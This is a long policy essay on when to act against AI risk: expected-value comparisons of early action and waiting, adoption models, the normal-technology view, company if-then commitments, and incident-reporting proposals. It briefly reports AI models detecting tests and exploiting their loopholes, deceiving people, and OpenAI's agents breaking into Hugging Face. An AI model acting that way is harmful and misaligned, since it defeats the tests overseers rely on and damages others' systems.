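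The list rightly includes false alarms. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famines in the 1970s, but famine was far less widespread than he expected. The fear of overpopulation, which he shared, contributed to India's sterilisation campaign of the mid-1970s, in which officials coerced millions of people. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a few, but by then the United States was building large numbers of its own. These mistakes did far more harm than wasting research money, and they should be counted alongside the case of the ozone layer.

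A fairer study would start with everything that scientific academies and governments warned about in, say, 1970, and follow each warning to the present. Nobody seems to have done this for technological dangers, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Even if the rate is high, some preparation could still be worthwhile. Grace points out that the biologists could be right to take precautions without thinking disaster was likely.

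### Preparation that has worked

Measurement has the best record. Asteroid surveys showed that the largest objects were no immediate threat, and British scientists found the ozone hole because they had nearly thirty years of measurements from Antarctica. Neither programme needed correct predictions to be useful or would have done much harm if the danger had not been real. Testing AI systems regularly and recording incidents the same way every year would have the same advantages.

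Rules that people could revise also worked well. The biologists relaxed their guidelines as they learned that the experiments were safe, and governments tightened the ozone treaty as the evidence against CFCs grew. In both cases people agreed on modest first rules before they fully understood the danger, and left themselves a way to change those rules. This approach suits AI better than a permanent law based on one forecast.

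Paying a few people to think about a danger early is cheap and can be valuable, as Szilard showed in 1939, but it helps if somebody with authority is ready to listen. Detailed technical solutions have a worse record when nobody yet understands how the danger works. Szilard would have started with iridium, and some of today's work on controlling superintelligence may look equally misplaced in twenty years. Researchers who can test their safety work on existing AI systems run less of this risk, because they can find out sooner when they are wrong.

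The Year 2000 experience also suggests spending less on systems that can fail without much harm. A school can fix a mistake in an AI-drafted timetable later, but a hospital that uses AI to set drug doses may not be able to correct a mistake before it harms a patient.

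## Acting early compared with waiting for evidence

History supports doing cheap early work, such as measurement, and making rules that people can revise. But it doesn't show how much a government should spend before it knows whether a danger is real, or what it would lose by waiting a few years to find out, and Premise 4 depends on comparing the two.

### Two dilemmas about timing

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who described the basic difficulty in 1980: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see what is wrong with a technology, they have built jobs, factories and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1910 could easily have limited cars but had no idea what they would do to the city. By 1960 it knew, but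 by then many residents lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

To address the problem, Collingridge wanted policies that people could adapt as evidence came in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests another approach, which is to work out as early as possible what might follow from regulating a technology or leaving it alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend a particular policy.

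Collingridge assumed that people who wait would learn more, which may be only partly true of AI. The safety report also finds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. A government that waits two years will have more incidents to study, but it may trust its safety tests less than it does today.

Existing laws would still apply to AI while governments waited to write specific rules for it. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers, and American prosecutors took him to court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the case to show that courts apply existing laws to technologies that have no rules of their own. It also warns that the opportunity to make good rules may not last. It considers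 the most extreme risks uncertain, but says that inaction now would be extremely harmful if the people who fear them are right.

Early rules can reach too far, as some of the first attempts to regulate cyberspace did. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Matthijs Maas, points out that AI mostly speeds up or changes activities that existing jurisdictions cover. For instance, a bank that uses AI to refuse a loan already has a regulator.

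### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and it would cost 1,000 if it were. A government that does nothing faces an expected loss of 100. Acting early costs 20 and halves the expected loss, saving 50, for an expected net gain of 30.

A government that waits spends nothing until it sees a warning sign. If the danger is real, there is a 60% chance that a sign appears in time. Late action also costs 20 but prevents only a fifth of the loss, because little time remains. Waiting therefore gives a 6% chance of saving 200 at a cost of 20, for an expected value of 10.8. Early action is clearly better, even though there is a 90% chance that the danger is not real and the money is wasted.

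| Assumptions | Early action | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 10.8 |
| Signs are 90% reliable and late action removes 45% of the loss | 30 | 38.7 |
| As in the first row, but early rules do harm of 25 if the danger is unreal | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| As in the first row, but both kinds of action cost 40 | 10 | 9.6 |
| As in the first row, but the danger has a 2% chance of being real | −10 | 2.2 |

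Better warning signs and a stronger late response make waiting the better policy. A moderate amount of harm from early rules does too, for example if they keep a useful medical tool out of hospitals. The result in that row is close, though, and acting early would again be better if the chance of danger were above about 11%. Higher costs also weaken the case for acting early more than the case for waiting, because a government that waits pays only if a sign appears.

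Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic or that the loss from a catastrophe would be very large, but people disagree about the other inputs. Yudkowsky would put the chance of a usable warning sign far below 60%. Defenders of the normal-technology view think that catastrophe is less likely, that society can do a good deal after the first harms appear, and that early restrictions themselves do serious harm. Researchers who doubt that today's safety work will apply to future systems would question whether early action could halve the loss.

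The example also treats early action and waiting as the only choices, but a government can prepare in ways that make waiting more effective. Going from the first row to the second raises the value of waiting by 27.9. If a government could achieve that improvement by spending 5 on measuring AI systems and training staff to respond, the net value of waiting would be 33.7, which is better than acting early. *Radical Optionality* argues similarly that because transformative AI might arrive within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do, and some government oversight is inevitable, officials should build the capacity to govern it while keeping their options open.

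### Which work can wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines how the value of work depends on when people do it. People see nearby problems more clearly than distant ones, which Ord calls nearsightedness, and this favours leaving detailed work until later. Other effects favour an early start. It is easier to set a field's direction before it has much momentum, researchers who improve their skills early can use them for longer, and a field that recruits early has more people when it needs them. Some work also has what Ord calls serial depth, where each step depends on the one before, so hiring ten times as many people in the final year won't make up for a late start.

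Ord recommended spending the following decade mostly on setting direction, gaining skills and growing the field, and leaving more of the direct work on particular risks until later. That decade has now passed, so by his reasoning the balance should have moved towards direct work, and shorter timelines move it further. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters especially for how people divide the work. One group could prepare for transformative AI in 2028 while another trains students who will be useful only if it arrives much later.

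*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a more specific test. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people could leave to a superintelligent AI that does what they intend. A problem can't wait if it will arrive before such an AI does, or if the chance to solve it will have passed by then. The chance could pass early because the first decision on a subject may set a precedent, some measures take years to have an effect, and people may agree to share power only while nobody knows who will hold it. Early work may also be worthwhile if it makes the AI's help available sooner, improves it or gives more people access to it.

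Drug discovery, which they would leave until AI can help, fails this test. Changing a rule that stops a ministry from using advanced AI would pass, because without the change the ministry could lack AI's help when it is most needed. Keeping access to leading models open to many countries and companies would also pass, because this becomes harder once one country or company is far ahead.

The test has two limitations. It assumes that people will have a superintelligent AI they can trust, so it can't justify delaying the research needed to make AI trustworthy. It also identifies work that can't wait, but doesn't show that anyone can do that work now. For example, a treaty on ownership of distant stars might set an important precedent, but anyone drafting it today would be guessing at nearly everything that matters.

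Robin Hanson has long argued that a large early effort makes sense mainly if AI will gain power in one sudden jump. If it develops more gradually, as most technologies have, he thinks people will be better able to control it once they can see what it looks like. They could invest their money in the meantime and pay for more research later. He would still have a few people think about the problem now.

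The argument for investing money now and spending it on research later is weaker if timelines are short. Money that earns 5% a year grows by 63% in ten years but only 16% in three. If advanced AI were three years away, paying for research today would be justified if it were just over 16% more useful per dollar than research done at the last moment. Early research could easily be that much more useful, because some research has to be done in steps that each depend on the one before.

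Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, doubted that foreseeing an important change gives people much influence over it. In a 2018 talk, he gave the example of someone in the eighteenth century who foresaw the Industrial Revolution. That person would have been right about its importance, but it is hard to say what they could have done to make it go better.

The difficulty of foreseeing what advanced AI will bring seems a strong objection to writing detailed rules now, but a weaker one to building basic institutions. Britain passed its first factory law in 1802 but did not appoint professional inspectors to enforce factory rules until 1833. Appointing them thirty years earlier could have protected many children, even if nobody understood where industrialisation would lead.

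### Economic models of learning

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that could raise productivity in many industries but also brings new risks. In their model, the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as people gradually learn how harmful it is.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find, surprisingly, that if a technology's damage would be large and in proportion to its productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more productive system would do more harm if it turned out to be dangerous, so it is more valuable to learn about the danger before everybody depends on it. Companies that don't bear all of the damage won't choose the best pace for society. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the two tentatively favour a tax on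 machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. A uniform rule would help but generally not be enough, which makes sense because a failure in a power grid does far more harm than one in an advertising agency.

These results depend on people learning about the risks as time passes. Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the advice changes if people learn by using AI instead. Delay then postpones the evidence as well as the harm, and faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. A government that restricted AI until it understood the effects might never get the evidence it was waiting for.

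Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can expand its use of a technology but can't reverse the expansion. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gives the gains more weight relative to the harm than the regulator does. They find that the best protection against the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

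The company may also go slower than the cap allows. Because it is more eager than society to expand, its caution suggests that it has learned something worrying, so the regulator has no reason to hurry it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which presents an earlier model, proposes a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard limit on experiments. The newer rule has the advantage that a regulator would still want to follow it later, even without having promised to. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a slower pace can allow time to build institutions and develop safeguards, and that their result still holds when they include this benefit.

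A real regulator could not simply copy the model's speed limit, because the model has only one company and so leaves out a foreign rival that ignores the limit. Someone would also have to decide how to measure the scale of AI. Learning by use doesn't suit every danger either. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its users will soon provide evidence, and the harm will be tolerable. But nobody should release an AI to everyone to find out whether it can help make a pandemic virus. Gans's argument therefore seems strongest for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, while the case for delay is strongest for harms that may happen only once.

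### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the name doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They think of AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent. They offer their forecast as the median outcome but don't give probabilities.

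"AI as Normal Technology" bases its forecast on the argument that laboratories can invent AI methods quickly, but turning those methods into products and getting organisations to use them takes much longer. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained substantially only when they redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on real roads.

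Test results differ most from practice where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, an American medical software company, developed a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One problem was that the tool used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis as an input, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet.

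Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) found the economic evidence still fairly ordinary in May 2026, with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and radiologists' jobs and pay rising despite predictions that AI would replace them.

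Sarma and colleagues report that people who expect faster change think a sufficiently capable AI could speed up its own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. An AI might redesign a factory, for example, which an electric motor couldn't do. Approval procedures, legal liability and the need for new infrastructure would still slow adoption. Current figures don't settle the dispute, because we would expect small economic effects after a few years whether the technology stays slow or its benefits come later.

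Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse should be outside the AI model. The model often can't distinguish marketing from fraud when someone asks it for a persuasive email. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the fraud regardless of who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly address AI-assisted biological weapons by controlling access to materials and equipment.

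Catastrophic misalignment is when an AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions on a disastrous scale. They call this a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help find out, much as new observations ruled out the threat from an asteroid in 2025. They expect dangerous behaviour to show up in small tasks first. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them from a shop, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. They accept that AI systems can deceive people, but treat this as an engineering problem that better AI can help to solve.

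Events since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote partly support them. After its agents misbehaved in 2026, OpenAI paused training and delayed a model, which is roughly the response they predicted. But they also think AI's risks come mainly from deploying it, and OpenAI had not released the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The slow spread of AI through the economy does not protect against an accident inside the company that makes it.

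The asteroid comparison is also limited because the risk from AI depends partly on what companies build and how much they spend on safety, so people can't simply measure it and wait for the result.

### The objection to expected values

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the worked example at the start. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. We have no useful record or precise model of AI catastrophe, so forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are just as uncertain, and some policies might increase the danger they aim to reduce. They also object that the calculation leaves out an important difference between funding defences and restricting what people may do. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable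 people can reject.

They are right that invented numbers deserve little trust. In the table, changing the chance of danger from 10% to 2% reverses the result. But a government still has to choose a budget, and if it spends nothing on a danger, it is acting as if the expected benefit of spending were too small, even if nobody writes down a probability. The calculation is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for producing an answer.

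They instead recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turned out to be wrong. Their main strategy is resilience, which means acting now so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Useful if AI becomes superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | Protecting a free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
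| Building capacity to govern AI | More expertise in government, research on risks, transparency rules | Yes |
| Defending against particular dangers | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading access and control | Openly released models, competition, several regulators | Could make it harder to control |

Most of this list is early preparation, and advocates of preparing for superintelligence could accept nearly all of it. Kokotajlo, for example, also wants whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government. The two sides disagree about the last row. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue those measures cautiously for now and be ready to change course. That may work for competition policy, but nobody can recall an openly released model once thousands of people have copied it. Since Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that hold up even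 if the assumptions behind them are wrong, they should be more careful about open release.

### Resilience and extraordinary intervention

Thompson admired the 2025 essay but wondered what would happen if it was wrong. He accepted its account of slow economic effects while worrying that AI might develop dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't foresee. Treating AI as abnormal, he wrote, could require the government to stop companies from selling products it considered too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor replied later in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

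They use "extraordinary" for interventions that have one or more of three features:

- They restrict activity because of harm that people expect but haven't yet seen.
- They restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals might misuse.
- They bypass ordinary government, for example through emergency declarations or executive orders.

The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification should be. Export controls on chips and voluntary tests before release are fairly modest by this standard. Requiring licences for every powerful model and banning open models would be much more extraordinary.

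Their main objection is to nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though every bomb needs nuclear material that is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent constraint, because the main techniques are widely known and openly available models are only months behind the best. To maintain that lead, governments would have to control more and more of what people can publish, build or share, and a single cheaper training method could still make those controls ineffective.

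Earlier attempts to restrict digital technology give some support to the case for waiting. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. Congress passed a much narrower version. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online shopping and banking. In both cases, policymakers misjudged where the danger lay, though the removal of the encryption restrictions also shows that an early mistake need not be permanent.

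Resilience would spread defence across society. In cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted tests of the systems that run schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report weaknesses in them. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them to repair their own systems.

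That example is encouraging but incomplete. The older tools only found flaws, which a skilled attacker still had to exploit. OpenAI's agents both found a way into Hugging Face and carried out the attack. Even if a hospital has the same AI as a criminal, it may be unable to replace its old equipment before the criminal attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for AI to spread through organisations, that the transition probably won't be smooth, and that limited restrictions could give defenders more time. These points make their policy more urgent than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. If dangerous capabilities become widely available a few months after they appear, work on a defence that takes three years to build has to start well before anyone sees the capability, so for misuse, their account supports premise 2.

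This approach also requires governments to get better at ordinary work. Congress has to provide funding, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to pass warnings on to thousands of schools and hospitals. Its supporters admit that the US government is bad at this, which is one reason presidents are tempted to act against a few AI companies instead. Advocates of restrictions can reply that a policy officials can carry out next month may be more useful than a better one they probably never will. That seems a good argument for temporary restrictions while the slower work proceeds, but that work would still be needed because nothing else would protect hospitals when the restrictions failed.

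Someone who expects superintelligence may doubt that stronger hospitals and better DNA screening would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the same defences would help against an AI acting on its own, because it would still have to get through secure systems and obtain materials. Their reply is plausible for an AI with limited advantages over people. It is much less reassuring if the AI can find weaknesses faster than all defenders combined, a possibility they largely exclude by rejecting the usual idea of superintelligence.

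### When early action makes things worse

Early warnings can also attract people to the technology. Telling investors or generals that AI may become the most powerful invention in history gives them a reason to want it first. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get early funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. OpenAI's founders worried about leaving advanced AI to Google, and some of its staff later left to start Anthropic, partly over safety concerns. Both companies became leading competitors in developing advanced AI.

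Altman may have been teasing a critic, and nobody can know how the decade would have gone without the warnings. Google already had large AI teams, and its researchers developed the design behind today's language models while working on translation. Commercial success would probably have started a race eventually. But even a few years' delay would have been valuable to people who thought they needed more time.

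In the worked example, a fairly small effect from publicity would reverse the conclusion. If the publicity around early action raised the chance of danger from 10% to 14%, early action would be worth 10, slightly less than waiting. At 16%, it would be worth nothing. This risk counts against dramatic warnings more than against quiet work such as training inspectors. Publicity also matters less for companies than it once did, because investors in 2026 already know that AI might be valuable. But a government that hears its rival may soon gain a decisive weapon is still likely to try to build one.

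Critics also argue that early rules protect the largest companies. A $5 million licence is a minor expense for a company spending billions, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that governments often favour small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, and doubts that governments have strong incentives to deal with misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about safety if most products rely on a few models. One flaw could then affect all of those products, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside the few companies that make the models would have the access needed to study them closely.

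The high cost of training leading models already favours large companies, so regulation is not the only cause of market concentration. Legislators can exempt smaller developers, and a duty to report serious incidents costs much less than a licence. The objection that regulation protects large companies from competition is strongest against rules that let existing companies or a friendly regulator decide who may enter the market.

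Early action can also lead its opponents to organise. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people sceptical of catastrophic AI risk came together in 2024, especially during the debate over a safety bill in California. Some were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority because of a danger it hadn't convincingly demonstrated. The governor vetoed the bill that September and commissioned the work that became the California report. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The failed bill still seems to have brought the later law forward.

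## Plans and commitments that take effect when a sign appears

A government or company can make an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated sign appears. People who disagree about timelines can agree on such a commitment. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year thinks the measure will take effect soon, while someone who expects it in fifty years thinks the promise will require little more than regular testing.

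### The parts of a commitment

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky works through the example of an AI that could do the job of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023.

| Part | In Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Sign | With the AI's advice, a malicious novice would have a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe |
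| Test | Experiments and exam questions that show how close the AI is to that ability |
| Measure | Users can't get such advice from the AI, and terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it |
| If the measure isn't ready | The company does not release the AI, or even store it |
| Who decides | The company at first, and later outside auditors and regulators |

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls the sign a tripwire and proposes six abilities that might warrant one.

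The ideal test would give some novices a laboratory and the AI, give others only the laboratory, and compare how many in each group made a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. Volunteers can attempt similar work with a harmless microbe. A human expert can play the AI's part in an online chat, which shows where advice helps most and provides questions to ask a real AI later. The cheapest substitute is a biology exam. An AI that does badly on the exam would probably be a poor weapons adviser, but one that does well may still be no help in a laboratory.

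Karnofsky therefore suggests a safety buffer, so that the measure takes effect when tests show the AI getting close to the tripwire. Testers also have to try hard to get the AI's best performance, because it may do better with different prompts or more tools.

### What deciding in advance saves

Suppose a safeguard takes eight months to build, and a test gives twelve months' notice of the danger. If executives spend six months arguing about what the result means and who should pay, the safeguard arrives two months late. If they have settled those questions beforehand and need only a month to confirm the result, the safeguard arrives three months early.

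Deciding in advance can also be much cheaper than building in advance. Building a $50 million safeguard now costs the full amount whether or not the sign appears. If the sign has a 40% chance of appearing within three years, spending $5 million on testing and building only if it appears has an expected cost of $25 million.

However, a promise shortens only the response delay. If the safeguard took fourteen months to build, even an instant decision would come too late. The company could use a larger buffer, which would give it more notice but also more false alarms. It could also promise to stop developing the AI until the safeguard was ready, so that its own AI could not become dangerous first. This pause would protect people when the safeguard took longer to build than the warning allowed, but it wouldn't protect them from a rival's AI, which is why competition has caused so much trouble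 for these promises.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of AI ability with levels of protection. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. The policy always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

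The policy worked best on weapons advice. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a strong enough case that its latest AI was safe in this respect, so it activated the next level of protection, which includes filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company would not have made its AI so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He helped to invent these policies, so he isn't neutral, but he also doubts whether this goal deserved so much effort.

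Anthropic also revised the policy several times, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In 2024 it stopped treating an early level of autonomous ability as a trigger for stronger protection and used it only as a prompt for more tests. It replaced a fixed safety buffer with informal estimates. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated the new protections, it decided that its security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that weapons advice would reach many more people if someone tricked the AI into giving it than if an employee stole the model. The argument is sensible, but a company about to be bound by a standard isn't the best judge of whether to relax it. Not all the revisions weakened the policy, since some added thresholds.

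In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are already available.

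Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly. It thought no company could provide the strongest protections alone. The think tank RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused anyway, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development.

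Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason. Anthropic's policy would have required a pause or a drastic slowdown if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but the arrangement was plainly a bad one, because the company that would have had to slow down was also the one deciding whether a threshold had been crossed.

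Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with safety goals that it will grade itself on. It would still delay a model able to automate the work of top research teams if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, or that every competitor about to have one had strong protections that Anthropic had yet to match. In a close race, it would rarely be sure that either condition held. Anthropic lists three further versions by the end of May.

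Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund were less alarmed, partly because the policy had always had an exception and partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But they also point out that by giving up the commitment to pause, Anthropic lost a credible way to show that it thought the danger serious. Hardly anyone will react as strongly to a report that admits a high risk and then justifies releasing the model.

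I think both sides are partly right. Anthropic had reserved the right to change course, but Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise. Governments or rivals who relied on that impression would have been planning for a pause that was never likely to happen.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, ranks dangerous abilities up to a top level called Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, says that the company had tested an unreleased model, Astra, for several days and had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra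 until it could meet stricter security controls.

The response delay was therefore a few days at most. OpenAI also acted before it was certain, which is consistent with Karnofsky's buffer. By 18 August it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of another kind, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is substantial for a company short of computing power.

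OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released it widely as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful hacking, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the most dangerous functions.

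It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its original promise. The 2023 framework allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after OpenAI had applied its safeguards. Karnofsky took this to mean that development would stop at the Critical level. By September 2026 OpenAI said that the level required "stronger safeguards during development and before release". The two rules may differ less than their wording suggests, because Astra might have scored below Critical once the safeguards were in place. But OpenAI both chose the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough, so outsiders had little way to check.

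OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August, just as a model was reaching the framework's highest level. The company said the changes made it stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says models now need a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

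### Promises without an outside enforcer

Both companies took real steps when their warning signs appeared. Filters, monitoring and a few weeks' delay were expensive, but a company could accept them without falling behind its competitors. But Anthropic abandoned the promise that might have delayed it by years.

In February Karnofsky doubted that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's short pauses in August only slightly weaken that prediction. Its later decisions to pause training and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its models misbehaved are stronger evidence against it. A company evidently can slow down on its own when its models alarm it, but it can also end the pause whenever it likes, and another company may be less easily alarmed.

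Karnofsky expected this weakness in 2024, when he wrote that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought policymakers might be able to write proven commitments into regulations in about two years. Those two years have passed, and California, New York and the EU now require leading developers to publish plans for managing the worst risks. These laws borrow ideas from the company policies, but Karnofsky said in February that no law had come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

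Under California's law, a large developer must publish its plan and can be penalized for ignoring it, which gives the plan some force when a warning sign appears. However, the developer can rewrite the plan as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. If a regulator could delay any weakening of the plan for, say, six months, it would be much harder for a developer to raise a threshold just before a model crossed it.

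An outside enforcer would also help with the problem that made Anthropic give up. If every leading company had to pause after the same test result, a pause would not hand the lead to the least careful one. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should be pushing harder for regulation. Foreign companies would remain a problem, as they are for almost any national rule.

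### Incident reporting in the EU

The EU's AI Act already has a public if-then rule. If a general-purpose model that could pose risks across society is involved in a serious incident, its developer must report the incident to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives companies two to fifteen days to file a first report, depending on the harm. This should considerably shorten the time it takes to respond.

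Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that some duties apply while a developer is still building a model for sale, but tools that a company builds only for itself, which may well be its most capable systems, remain largely outside the law. Chan and colleagues make a similar complaint about mandatory reporting in general. They say current rules either cover the use of AI in AI research poorly or don't specify which measurements a company must report. A company could therefore automate most of its research without any outsider knowing.

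The reporting duty also begins only after something has gone wrong. A death or a power cut is a reportable incident, but a test showing that a new model could cause one may not be. Once an incident is reported, the only required response is for the company to correct the problem. The AI Office can ask questions and impose fines, but the law doesn't tie particular kinds of incident to particular emergency measures.

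### An early warning system modelled on bank supervision

Mehta tries to fill those last gaps by borrowing from the rules regulators wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. Before 2008, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound and paid too little attention to the risk that many would fail together. He sees the same weakness in company safety policies. A trick that defeats one company's AI safeguards may work on its competitors' systems before any of them has finished an internal review.

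He proposes a system with two layers. The first is a route for warnings. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send standard reports to a public coordinator, who would pass each one to the team responsible for that kind of danger. Separate teams would handle hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each team would be independent of the company that sent the report and would have a plan agreed beforehand, such as cutting off network access.

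The second layer adjusts precautions to the risk, much as banks must hold more capital against risky loans. One measure of risk multiplies three numbers:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

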